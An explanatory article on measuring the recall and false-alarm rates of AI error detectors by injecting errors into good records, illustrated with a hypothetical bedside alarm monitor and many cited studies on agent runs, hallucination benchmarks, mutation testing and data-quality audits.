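# Testing AI error detectors with injected errors when no labelled failures exist

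## Testing a detector on errors made on purpose

Many organisations that run AI systems use a second system, called a detector, to check the work for mistakes afterwards. A detector may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, or a language model that reads a record of the work and gives a verdict. Before relying on a detector, its users want to know how many failures it catches and how often it flags good work. If the available records contain no known failures, they can test the detector by error injection. Testers edit good records to turn them into failures, then count how many of the edited records the detector flags.

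An error is one specific departure from what the system should have done, and a failure is a record that contains at least one error. The figure that testers most want is recall, the share of failures that the detector flags:

recall = failures flagged ÷ all failures

Without known failures, we cannot calculate a detector's recall, the share of all failures that it flags. Reading the flagged records gives only its precision, the share of flagged records that are failures, because the failures it missed are among the records that nobody read.

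Reading records at random can find failures that a detector missed, but it takes more reading as failures become rarer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) presents AI scanners that search the logs of AI agents for signs that a benchmark is flawed. The team calculated that a usable estimate of recall takes about 100 verified violations, which would put the lower bound near 0.78 if the true recall were 0.85. If one log in ten contains a violation, people must read about 1,000 logs to collect that many. The team over-sampled logs that the scanners had flagged and still struggled to reach 100. For one scanner, the estimated recall was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00, so the scanner could be good or poor. Clear violations were so scarce that the team made extra ones to help develop the scanners, but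 it excluded these from the final scores.

Engineers had the same problem long before AI. In the 1970s programmers seeded known bugs into code and used the share that testers found to estimate how many unknown bugs remained. Mutation testing, which scores a program's tests on small deliberate changes to its code, is a related method. In hardware, Chessin's *Injecting Errors For Fun and Profit* (2010) recounts how background radiation flipped about one bit per processor per year in the cache of a Sun Microsystems chip. At that rate a customer with 384 processors had a failure a day, but engineers testing error-handling code needed errors far more often, so Sun's engineers wrote a program that planted bad bits on command. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) warns that such tests suit "emulated faults only". It cites an experiment in which ion radiation, electromagnetic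 interference and signals forced onto a chip's pins produced different types of errors and exercised different detection mechanisms.

### A bedside alarm

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI monitor at the bedside to read the patient's trace, a running record of heartbeat and breathing. The monitor must sound an alarm for at least 10 seconds whenever the trace requires one. A detector later reviews recordings of the trace and the sound, and flags those in which the monitor seems to have failed. The archive has 1,000 recordings and no known failures.

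The testers pick 200 recordings in which the alarm sounded. They delete the alarm in 100 and cut it to 4 seconds in the other 100. In 100 recordings without an alarm, they alter the patient's trace so that one should have sounded, but don't add it. Then they add 300 unaltered recordings and run the detector on all 600.

| Recordings | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm deleted | 100 | 98 |
| Alarm cut to 4 seconds | 100 | 92 |
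| Trace altered so that an alarm was due | 100 | 80 |
| Untouched | 300 | 15 |

Deleting, shortening and altering a trace are injection operators, which are defined edits that turn a good trace into a failure. An error made this way is an injected error, and the unedited trace is its clean parent.

The detector flagged 270 of the 300 edited recordings, a recall of 90%. It also flagged 15 of the 300 good recordings, a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A false alarm here is a mistaken flag from the detector, regardless of what the bedside monitor did.) Of its 285 flags, 270 were correct, a precision of 95%. The testers set the prevalence, the share of recordings that are failures, at 50%.

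Most detectors produce a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a recording is flagged. The detector's operating point is its recall and false-alarm rate at that threshold, here 90% and 5%. Lowering the threshold would catch more failures but also flag more good recordings.

The testers can also run the detector on the 300 clean parents. If it flags 18 of them, or 6%, the edits raised the flag rate by 84 percentage points. This difference is the detector's paired discrimination, which is how much more often, or more severely, it marks down edited records than their clean parents. Each pair shares the same patient, ward and recording equipment, so the comparison isolates the effect of the edit, although the edit may have changed more than the testers intended.

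### Where the errors in a test set come from

Injection is one of several ways to obtain failures. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a meta-study of benchmarks for hallucination detection, sorts test sets into three classes by provenance, meaning how the errors got into them. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that the evidence does not support, but the three classes also fit other kinds of AI failure.

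Natural errors are those that a system makes on its own in ordinary use. RAGTruth, for example, is a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved documents, which annotators then checked for unsupported passages. Such data come closest to real use, but the builders of the test set have little control over how many errors they get, or of what kind.

Semi-natural errors are mistakes that a system makes by itself, but under conditions arranged to provoke them. PsiloQA withholds the text a model needs to answer a question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that models are likely to answer wrongly. Both over-represent the kinds of error that their conditions provoke.

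Builders of synthetic test sets create the errors or misleading evidence directly. HADES alters existing text, HaluEval generates hallucinated answers and filters them, and FaithEval constructs contexts that contradict themselves or lack the answer to the question. Builders can cover the error types they want and balance the classes, but the test set may contain artifacts of how it was made.

In the hospital example, a natural error is an alarm that the monitor failed to sound on the ward. If engineers feed the monitor noisy traces until it misses an alarm, that error is semi-natural. The altered traces show how similar injected and semi-natural errors can be. The testers changed the trace but kept the monitor's silence from the original, so the error is injected. If they had run the monitor on the altered trace and it had stayed silent, the error would be semi-natural because the monitor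 would have made it itself.

Belikova and Rykov put the consequence into a formula. The score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* is an average,

S(d; B) = E[ μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) ], over cases drawn from D_B

where ℓ is the true label, ℓ̂ the detector's answer, μ the scoring rule and D_B the benchmark's own distribution of cases. Provenance shapes D_B. A hospital wants the same average over the distribution of cases on its wards, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the two agree. The meta-study accordingly warns that performance on synthetic data need not carry over to natural failures. This warning rests on how the benchmarks are built: the study's own experiment concerns how to score marked passages of text, and it did not measure a drop from synthetic to natural errors.

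### Five premises

Transfer is the question of whether a result obtained on injected errors also holds on natural ones. The step from "it catches injected errors" to "it will catch natural errors", with figures to match, needs five premises:

1. Every edit creates a failure, and the untouched records are sound.
2. The detector reacts to the error, and not to an edit trace, a by-product of the editing that reveals the injected error without being part of it.
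3. Injected errors match natural ones in kind, proportion and difficulty.
4. The good records in the test resemble those met in use.
5. The testers adjust the figures for prevalence.

A claim about recall depends on the first three premises. A claim about the false-alarm rate depends on premise 4 and on the untouched records being free of errors. Precision in use depends on all five.

Premise 1 may fail in the hospital example because some of the deleted alarms may have been false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014) reports on 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that sounded in five intensive care units over 31 days. Trained annotators judged 88.8% of them false. If the hospital's archive were similar and nobody had checked it, most deletions would remove a false alarm, which corrects the record instead of adding an error. The untouched recordings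 may also contain errors, since "no known failure" may only mean that nobody looked. Suppose 6 of the 300 contain a missed alarm and the detector flags all 6. Then 6 of the 15 flags counted as false alarms are correct, and the detector's true false-alarm rate is 9 out of 294, about 3%.

Labelling injected errors takes even more care when testers disturb a live run instead of editing a finished record, because the system can respond in different ways. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed false information to AI agents doing simulated retail and airline work. In one set-up, a booking tool reports success although the reservation has not changed. An agent can notice this before it tells the customer anything only if it reads the reservation back first. The researchers examined 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point.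 The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these runs, so a tester who labelled all 44 "ignored the evidence in front of it" would have mislabelled 27. Testers therefore have to check what happened in each run before labelling it.

Premise 2 concerns marks that the editing leaves behind. If the testers delete an alarm by writing digital silence over it, they also remove the hum of the ward. A detector that responds to the missing hum could flag 98 of the 100 deletions but no natural missed alarms. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in its own data. The paper studies detectors of agent failures, and because labelled examples of the failures it needed "do not exist at scale", the researchers planted some in real runs. One edit made a step in a coding agent's run depend on an outdated version of a file. This broke a regularity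 that holds in every unedited run, so a simple check for that regularity picked out the edited steps perfectly without analysing the fault itself.

Zhao and colleagues had set five conditions for using injected faults as evidence: the fault matches a documented type; a check that looks only for marks left by the injection cannot easily find it; injected and clean runs remain statistically comparable; the labels do not depend on any detector; and people confirm that the fault is real. These conditions overlap with premises 1 and 2 and with the part of premise 3 about the kind of fault. They do not cover whether faults occur in natural proportions or how rare failures are in use. Even so, neither of the team's two injected data sets met all five, and the team did not count the results as evidence. A second data set, made by changing values in the runs and rebuilding the dependencies, no longer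 had the mark, but three of the five conditions remained undetermined and the human check was still outstanding.

Premise 3 is separate because an edit can be clean and real but still be the wrong one to test with. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a detector for AI agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The detector targets silent failures, in which the agent gives the right value but skips the work that would justify it. The experimenters produced 50 of these failures by withholding either the agent's navigation tools or its cross-checking tools. The detector caught all 50, while a check of the values alone caught none. But the paper describes this perfect recall as holding "by construction", because the detector's rules check whether the agent used those same tools. The rules would therefore pass an agent that used every tool on the wrong document.

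*Proportion* matters because recall differs between operators. The hospital detector caught 98% of deleted alarms and 80% of the failures made by altering the trace. If 80% of natural failures resembled the altered traces and the other two kinds made up 10% each, the expected recall would be 83% instead of 90%. The effect of *difficulty* is harder to see from the table. Every deleted alarm comes from a recording in which the monitor did sound, so the monitor could read its trace. Natural misses probably cluster on traces that are hard for both the monitor and the detector to read.

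Injected faults may rank models correctly even when they differ in type from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares injected faults in data pipelines with 10 real incidents, scoring three language models on how often they name the right cause first. The models scored 0.43, 0.19 and 0.11 on the injected faults and 0.70, 0.45 and 0.10 on the real ones, so their order was the same. The two sets of faults had no types in common, and the distance between their distributions was 1.0, the largest possible. The matching order is encouraging but weak evidence, because three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The top two models also scored much higher on the real faults than on the injected ones.

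Premise 4 is the same assumption as premise 3, applied to good records instead of failures. In the intensive-care study, one patient, whose heartbeats registered only faintly in some leads, accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. A detector's measured false-alarm rate could vary a lot depending on whether the 300 untouched recordings include such patients.

The adjustment in premise 5 is arithmetic. With recall R, false-alarm rate F and prevalence π,

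precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

At the test set's prevalence of 50%, this gives the 95% precision found above. If one recording in 1,000 on the wards is a failure, then 100,000 recordings contain 100 failures and 99,900 good recordings. The detector flags 90 of the failures and 4,995 of the good recordings, so precision falls to 1.8%, even though the detector and its operating point are the same.

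## Ways of editing recorded data to create a failure

An injection operator creates a failure by editing a record to break a requirement, so testers can only inject errors that some requirement rules out. So far the bedside monitor has had one requirement, the 10-second alarm. Suppose the hospital also requires the alarm to start within 5 seconds, the screen to show the right heart rate, and the monitor to stay silent otherwise. Testers can then use six operators, each with an adjustable strength, which is how far the edited record departs from the requirement.

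| Operator | Edit to the recording | Label | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove a required alarm | Missed alarm | Share of the recording's alarms removed |
| Shortening | Cut a 30-second alarm to 4 seconds | Alarm too short | Seconds missing from the required 10 |
| Delay or reordering | Move the alarm 20 seconds later | Late alarm | Seconds past the deadline |
| Substitution | Change the displayed heart rate from 38 to 83 | Wrong reading | Gap between the true and false values |
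| Addition | Insert an alarm over a normal trace | Needless alarm | Length and number of inserted alarms |
| Altered input | Make a normal trace dangerous and keep the silence | Missed alarm | How far the trace passes the alarm limit |

Testers have little to adjust when they use deletion on a recording with a single alarm. If the recording has several, they can delete one and leave the rest, which may make the failure harder to spot. They can also use deletion on text, for example by removing a fact from a clinical note.

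Shortening an alarm does not always create a failure, so the label needs more care. Cutting a 30-second alarm to 12 seconds breaks no requirement, so the recording is still labelled good. Such recordings show whether the detector flags every shortened alarm or only those that are too short. Alarms cut to 9, 7 and 4 seconds show how recall varies with the size of the shortfall.

Delaying an alarm moves the whole alarm later, but it may still meet the deadline if the delay is small. Reordering swaps two events, so it creates a failure only if a requirement specifies their order. For example, if the monitor may stop an alarm only after a nurse acknowledges it, testers can move the acknowledgement to after the stop.

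Substitution can make a record contradict itself. If the heart rate appears both on the screen and in a log, testers must change it in both, unless they want to test for the contradiction. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) prompts a language model to put exactly one mistake into a sentence of reasoning and to locate every instance of the fact being changed. The false value must be one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, which keeps it plausible. With AI agents, testers can instead change an argument in a tool call.

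Adding content to a record creates a failure only if a requirement forbids that content. An extra alarm is an error because the monitor must not raise alarms on a normal trace, and an extra sentence in a summary is an error if the source document does not support it.

Altering the input leaves the output as the system produced it, so any marks of editing are in the input. *MiniCheck* (2024) edits the input this way for fact-checking. Each fact in a claim depends on two sentences in a document, and the method removes one of them to produce a new document. The claim stays the same but should now lack support. Since other sentences may supply the missing information, GPT-4 checks whether the fact still follows from what remains, and the method keeps the new document only if it does not.

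### Editing a record or disturbing a run

Testers can apply these operators to stored records with little effort, even if nobody can run the system again. But the edit may contradict the rest of the record. Suppose a nurse pressed the silence button 12 seconds into an alarm. If the testers delete the alarm, the recording shows the nurse silencing a monitor that was already silent, and a detector could flag the stray button press. The testers could delete the press too, but they would then be guessing what the nurse would have done without the alarm.

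Testers can also change one event in a recorded run and let the system's software generate what follows. With a hospital monitor, for example, they can feed the recorded trace to its software, block the alarm at a chosen moment and let the software continue. If the software sounds a louder alarm after 30 seconds without an acknowledgement, the new recording will include that alarm. The software's later events are consistent with the error because it produced them in response. Replay can't show how a nurse would have responded, so the testers need to simulate the nurse or end the recording before the nurse acts.

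Research on AI agents uses two forms of replay. *Who&When Pro* (2026) repeats the opening steps of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. It contains 12,326 failed runs and, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data, includes only injections that turn success into failure. *AgenTracer* (2025) and *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) regenerate the whole run, so the steps before the error may drift away from the original. If they do, the two runs differ in more than the error, and the original is no longer a true clean parent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that *Who&When Pro* raises this objection but does not report how often drift occurs.

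Restarting a run from a saved state can also go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools fail at random, and used a fixed script instead of a language model to continue from each. With a tool-failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original continuation, and at 20%, 20 did. The saved states did not include the run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the restored runs drew different numbers from the original. Comparing copies restored from the same state would not have exposed the fault, because the copies always matched. Checking the final outcome would not have exposed it either, because the outcome never differed. When they saved the position too, all 24 runs matched the original.

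A simple control is to replay the unedited run first. *VERSE* (2026) injects a fault into a coding agent's successful run only if the run still solves the task when replayed without changes. Without this check, a failure might come from the replay rather than the fault.

Replay also gives the system a chance to recover. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) injects faults into AI systems that search for documents in several steps, then reruns the later steps. Some runs still reach the right answer, and the paper excludes these when scoring how well a diagnostic tool locates the fault, because they contain no final failure to explain. Testers whose requirements cover individual steps would keep them, since the faulty step is an error whatever the final answer. Replayed runs can still contain traces of the edit. In one part of *Who&When Pro*, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found the faulty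 step 99.7% of the time by picking the last step that contained any reasoning.

Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers share a job, face a similar choice between injecting a failure and injecting its cause. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared the two in Hadoop, a data-processing system, in *How Far Have We Come in Detecting Anomalies in Distributed Systems*. The job hung immediately when they killed a process, but when they planted a bug in the same code, the process raised an error and began cleaning up during the 15 seconds or so it took to exit. A detector could use those signs to catch the problem early, but killing the process doesn't produce them. In another case, Hadoop recovered from a killed task by restarting it, whereas a planted bug made every restart fail.

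The drawback of planting bugs is that most do nothing. Of 22,000 injected into Hadoop, only 2,075 were in code that ran. Yang and colleagues used runs with dormant bugs as their 1,314 normal records, so these had gone through the same injection process as the 1,314 anomalous ones. Deeplog, which reads system logs, had a recall of 90.6% and a precision of 99.1%. A detector based on the path of each request had a recall of 90.1% and a precision of 87.1%, while one based on resource use had a recall of 79.5% and a precision of 68.9%. These figures measure how well the detectors caught disturbances, whether or not the job failed, and 299 of the anomalous runs still produced the right output. Only five of the anomalous runs were silent hangs, too few to measure recall on that type.

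### Where the edits come from

Fixed rules, such as "cut the alarm to 4 seconds", are easy to apply and repeatable, and they leave no doubt about what changed. But they cover only the errors somebody thought of, and a rule that ignores context can produce odd records. Some rules can also be applied in only a few places. When Zhao and colleagues looked for places to inject faults in 660 recorded agent runs, they found 2,077 where they could remove the source of a value but only 16, all in six runs, where they could make a value out of date.

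Rules mined from real errors provide better evidence that the injected kinds of error occur in practice. Yang and colleagues matched their 12 types of injected bug to a study of bugs in OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform, and covered 21 of the study's 23 categories. This approach needs a collection of real errors, which often come from another system and may not be typical of the one being tested. Yang and colleagues, for example, used OpenStack's bugs to justify the bugs they injected into Hadoop. Their tool also chose bug types and locations at random by default, so the types were realistic but their proportions were not taken from real use.

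A language model told to write an error can fit it to the context, for example by adding an infinite loop to a program or a plausible mistake to a calculation. Kong and colleagues gave a model 14 error modes that other researchers had drawn from more than 150 real failures of multi-agent systems, and had it alter runs that had succeeded. The model either changed an agent's input so that the agent would go wrong, which makes the error semi-natural, or replaced the agent's output, which makes the error injected. The team kept 9,533 runs that then failed, and labelled each with the error it had planned. A run could pass this filter without the agent having made the planned error.

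The main drawback of using a language model to create failures is that the labels are uncertain. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of producing false summaries to train a detector. In the direct method, a model adds a specified type of error to each sentence of an accurate summary. In the indirect method, the model first writes a version of the source document that contradicts the original, then summarises that version accurately. The resulting summary is false relative to the original document, but it may contain fewer traces of editing because its sentences were not altered. Their best detectors came from the indirect method. However, they could not guarantee that every summary was correctly labelled as false or accurate, and they also tried a version in which people had labelled half of the examples.

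### Seven error classes in scientific data

Software that builds databases by reading published papers makes many mistakes, and nobody knows which values are wrong. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested detectors on simulated databases, each with about 1,300 reports on 400 invented materials. They used fixed rules to make 15% of the values wrong. The table gives the edits and the recall of four detection layers working together.

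| Error class | Edit | Share of errors | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit or scale | Multiply or divide by 10 or 1,000 | 18% | 100% |
| Copied error | Repeat one wrong value in two to four reports | 16% | 78% |
| Misread digit | Swap in a similar-looking digit or drop the decimal point | 14% | 57% |
| Label swap | Store a different quantity as the target property | 14% | 96–98% |
| Wrong material | Use another material's value | 14% | 55% |
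| Lost context | Raise the value by a factor of about 2.5 to 20 | 12% | 96–98% |
| Invented value | Draw a value from the range found across materials | 12% | 68% |

The team also discarded any edit that changed a value by less than about 5%, because ordinary measurement error could have caused a change that small.

The four layers caught different errors. The first checked for values outside the plausible range. It raised no false alarms, but caught only 38% of unit errors. The second tested an equation linking the value to two other quantities. It caught 82% of errors in reports that gave all three quantities, but only 33% overall, because most reports did not. The third compared reports of the same material and caught 58% of errors at a precision of 0.98, but it needs at least three reports. The fourth, a model that predicted each value from similar materials, caught 72% at a precision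 of 0.84. Flagging every value that any layer flagged caught 81% of errors at a precision of 0.85.

The 81% depends on the mix of errors. If the only errors were wrong materials, misread digits and invented values, in equal numbers, recall would be 60%. Manoj and colleagues chose the mix to resemble their experience with a real database, but did not estimate it from that database. They accept that the percentages are not predictions for real data and use them only to compare the layers. Even that comparison may favour the prediction model, because the simulated materials are easier to predict than real ones.

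The team also edited real measurements of two crystals, introducing ten errors one at a time and checking 16 equations that the values should satisfy. The checks caught eight of them. A dropped decimal point produced a discrepancy of 17.9 standard uncertainties, above the threshold of 3, while a 10% error produced one of 0.9. The 80% recall mostly reflects how many of the ten errors were large.

To study natural errors, the researchers examined 112 values that their software had accepted from three papers. Thirty were defective, and a set of simple checks caught 21 of them (70%). These checks differed from the ones that gave 81% recall, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how far recall falls on natural errors. But most of the missed errors were correct numbers under a wrong but permissible label, and plausible errors were also the hardest to catch in the simulation.

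### Corrupted sound recordings

Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio*, tested SelfClean, a detector that ranks recordings by how likely they are to be faulty, on both injected and natural faults. For the injected faults, they took 2,000 five-second clips of everyday sounds, which they assumed to be clean, and corrupted 5, 10 or 20% of the training clips. They made near-duplicates by adding noise to a clip, cropping it or mixing it. For off-topic clips, they substituted noise, unrelated audio or a very noisy version of the original. For label errors, they replaced the correct category with another chosen at random.

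They then tested SelfClean on 1,000 music tracks with known duplicates and wrong labels, and on 763 recordings of industrial pumps that experts reviewed. The table shows average precision, which is close to 1 when nearly all the faulty recordings are at the top of the list.

| Fault | Injected, 5% | Injected, 10% | Injected, 20% | Natural, music | Natural, pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.606 | 0.595 | 0.625 | 0.977 | 0.121 |
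| Off-topic | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.341 | not tested | 0.328 |
| Label error | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.182 | 0.750 |

Average precision tends to rise with the share of faulty recordings, even if the detector gets no better at telling faulty recordings from good ones. The AUROC, the probability that a faulty recording ranks above a good one, does not have this problem. For off-topic clips, the AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.673 as the injection rate rose from 5% to 20%, although average precision went up.

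For label errors, the AUROC was at least 0.98 at every injection rate but only 0.741 on the music tracks, so a difference in how common the errors were cannot explain the drop. A likely reason is that a randomly assigned category is often obviously wrong, while people who mislabel music tend to confuse similar genres. However, the recordings changed along with the errors, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from injection. Natural near-duplicates were easier to find than injected ones in the music but much harder to find in the pump recordings, where the repetitive sound makes different recordings seem alike.

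### Building a balanced test set

The following procedure works for edited records and for replayed runs.

1. **Choose the requirements.** Write each one so that a person could check it in a single record. Pick an operator for each and a range of strengths, including some close to the limit.

2. **Select eligible records.** To delete an alarm, testers need a recording in which an alarm was due and sounded properly, and someone should confirm both. Count the eligible records before setting targets, since some operators may have very few. Set aside a separate random sample to remain untouched.

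3. **Edit.** Inject one error per record, so that recall for each operator has a clear meaning. Note the operator, its strength and the place of the edit. Save the untouched records with the same software, so that the file format does not give the edited ones away.

4. **Verify.** Check that each edited record breaks the intended requirement and discard those that do not. Count the discards for each operator and replace them, or the operators that fail most often will be under-represented. For replayed runs, first confirm that the unedited run still succeeds.

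5. **Keep the clean parent.** Give it an identifier that links it to every version made from it, and run the detector on both to measure paired discrimination.

6. **Balance the set.** Use similar numbers of failures for each operator and strength, and about as many untouched records as failures. The hospital could use 50 failures from each of the six operators and 300 untouched recordings.

7. **Split by source record.** If developers will train or tune the detector on part of the set, put a clean parent and all its edited versions on the same side of the split. Otherwise the detector may do well on the test by recognising a recording it has already seen. *ReCast* groups agent runs by benchmark, question and reference answer, then assigns whole groups to training or testing. This requires a record of where each run came from. Zhao and colleagues left *Who&When Pro* out of their benchmark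 partly because its documentation had no common identifier for the source run, so they could not treat repeated injections into the same opening steps as independent. The hospital should also keep all recordings of one patient together.

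## Does each edit really create a failure?

An edited recording is a failure only if the edit broke a requirement, and the original recording is clean only if it contained no error. Either condition can be false in the hospital's test set. A shortened alarm may still last the required 10 seconds. Testers may delete the alarm from one audio channel and leave it on another. A language model asked to write a false log entry may return half a sentence, or an entry that happens to be true. The original recording may already contain a late alarm that nobody noticed.

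### How wrong labels change the scores

Suppose that a share *e* of the edited records are not failures. The detector flags the real failures at its true recall R. If it treats the rest like any other good record, it flags them at its false-alarm rate F, so

measured recall = (1 − e)R + eF

With R = 0.90, F = 0.05 and e = 0.20, this gives 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. The detector appears to miss 27% of failures when it misses 10%.

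Now suppose that a share *c* of the supposedly good records hide failures. Then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − c)F + cR

With c = 0.10, the result is 0.045 + 0.09 = 0.135, nearly three times the true rate. Of the hospital's 300 untouched recordings, 30 would contain an error the testers don't know about, and they would count 27 correct flags as false alarms.

Wrong labels can also rank detectors in the wrong order. A second detector with a recall of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 is worse than the first on both measures, but with e = 0.20 its measured recall is 0.74, just above the first detector's 0.73. Its measured recall is higher because it flags more of the harmless edits.

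If testers know *e*, they can solve the first formula for R and spot suspicious scores. For example, when 20% of the edits are harmless, a perfect detector scores 0.80. A detector that scores 0.95 must be flagging at least three quarters of the harmless edits, so it is probably reacting to the editing itself.

Both formulas are approximations. Harmless edits may still leave traces that the detector flags, which would raise measured recall and hide the labelling problem. If natural failures among the records treated as good are harder to detect than injected errors, they will inflate the false-alarm rate by less than the formula predicts.

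### Edits that change nothing that matters

Software engineers have studied harmless edits for decades. In mutation testing, an altered copy of a program is called a mutant, and a mutant that behaves like the original on every input is called an equivalent mutant. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of 1 stops at the same point whether its condition is "less than 10" or "not equal to 10". No test can catch an equivalent mutant, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

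Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% of all mutants. Language models seem to produce more of them than fixed rules do. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), Foster, Harper and colleagues had a model write privacy bugs into Android code. Of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, 25% were identical to the original code. The team also examined 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent, compared with the 10–15% it cites as typical of rule-based tools. In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a comment, such as one describing a bug that the code did not contain.

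*LLMorpheus* (2024) reports a similar contrast among mutants that no test had caught: 105 of 517 model-written mutants were equivalent, compared with 5 of 430 from a rule-based tool. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) instead treats the proportion as negligible in practice and does not filter out equivalent mutants. Part of the disagreement may come from which mutants are counted. The Meta and *LLMorpheus* samples exclude mutants that tests had already caught, and since tests never catch equivalent mutants, these make up a larger share of what remains. Testers who want subtle errors will be choosing from a similar set of uncaught mutants.

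Some equivalent mutants can be found by compiling the original and the mutant and comparing their machine code. If the code matches, the programs are equivalent, but equivalent programs can also compile to different code. Shu and colleagues compared this technique with trained classifiers on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs in C. They scored each approach by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

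| Method | Best F1, Java | Best F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compiled code | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Conventional classifiers | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Classifiers built on pre-trained code models | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Code models given further training scored best, and models that were only prompted scored worse. The comparison puts compilers at a disadvantage, because the team counted code that would not compile as a wrong answer. It may also overstate how well the trained classifiers would do on unfamiliar code, because their training and test pairs came from the same 19 Java and 18 C programs.

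Foster and colleagues asked a language model whether the two versions of the code always did the same thing. It found 47% of the equivalent mutants, with a precision of 0.79. When the team first discarded identical code and removed added comments, the combined process reached a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.95. They attribute this mostly to how obvious the remaining cases were, not to the model's skill at judging equivalence.

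In text, an edit often creates no failure because the information it removes also appears elsewhere. Deleting a drug from one line of a clinical note creates no omission if another line still lists it. Someone has to search the rest of the record to catch this, because comparing the versions before and after the edit will not reveal it.

### A false effect from truncated answers

Model-written errors can go wrong more drastically. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a case from July 2026 in which every supposed error in one data set was defective. The study tested three language models, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, as judges of whether an answer was faithful to a text. For the Turkish part, DeepSeek read a short passage and wrote two answers, one faithful to the passage and one meant to contradict it. The judges had to pick the faithful one.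 The English pairs came from HaluEval.

GLM's accuracy was about 0.64 in Turkish and 0.96 in English. The other two judges scored 0.99 and 0.85 in Turkish. GLM had scored 0.54 on an initial sample of 50 items, and its score remained low when Ballı increased the sample to 500. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 0.68, so chance could not explain the low score.

Ballı then looked for a cause. GLM split Turkish words into fewer pieces than the other judges did, which was evidence against tokenization as the cause. Technical reports suggested that GLM had seen relatively little Turkish in training. To test whether the effect came from the language or from the model that wrote the answers, Ballı had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead in a controlled experiment. GLM scored 1.00 on these and 0.61 on a matching set of 200 by DeepSeek. This looked like a real interaction between the model that wrote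 the answers and the model that judged them, and Ballı made it the paper's central result.

Ballı then read twenty of DeepSeek's items, and none contained a proper wrong answer. Across the set, 81.0% of the "wrong" answers were the cut-off start of a conversational opening such as "Of course", and 6.8% were other fragments. The remaining 12.2% repeated the faithful answer word for word, so a judge could have chosen correctly only by luck.

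The cause was a length limit of five tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. That was enough for a judge replying "A" or "B", but the program used the same limit when DeepSeek wrote its answers. Gemini's answers went through separate code without the limit, which is why changing the author appeared to remove the effect. Ballı raised the limit for writing to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out conversational openings. The share of valid wrong answers then rose from 0% to 98.8%, and their average length rose from 2.1 words to 20.0. GLM's accuracy on 80 of the new items was 1.00, and the language effect disappeared.

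The larger sample and the controlled experiment had both made the false result more convincing, because they measured the judges' behaviour without checking whether the items were valid. The fault also distorted a real effect. As a judge, DeepSeek chose the version of an answer formatted as a bullet point 43% of the time when the Turkish answers had one or two words, and 81% of the time when they had 16 or more.

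### What comparing strings can establish

According to Ballı, when a fixed rule edits a correct answer to make it wrong, a program can confirm the edit by comparing the two strings. To demonstrate this, Ballı wrote a script to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but made it silently skip 20 of them. The comparison correctly sorted all 50 into changed and unchanged, at no cost. Ballı contrasts this with wrong answers that a model writes from scratch, which a person has to read because there is no rule to check them against.

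The contrast is useful but slightly overstated. A string comparison would also have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that copied the faithful one, and a length check would have caught most of the rest. Ballı recommends measuring both, and reading 15 to 20 items from each combination of model, language and prompt. Simple checks like these would not catch a fluent, complete answer that happens to be true.

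A string comparison can show that the text changed, but not that the new text is wrong. Equivalent mutants (changed programs that behave the same as the original) pass this check, as do edits that replace "10" with "ten" or shorten an alarm from 30 seconds to 12.

Comparing the new answer with a reference answer is a stronger check. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) has a model put one slip into the working of a school maths problem and carry it through, and keeps the result only if the final number differs from the reference. This works if the reference is right and each problem has only one correct answer. Otherwise, a correct answer can be counted as wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) sampled 20 maths answers that an earlier study had labelled incorrect and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers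 but only one in the reference, and in other cases the checking software failed to recognise the same answer in another format.

An earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Some of those "wrong" answers were in fact correct. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data set after a fuller check, and with the correct answers gone, the gap on the same benchmark was 9%. They studied training, but a detector tested on the original labels would have been penalized for accepting correct answers.

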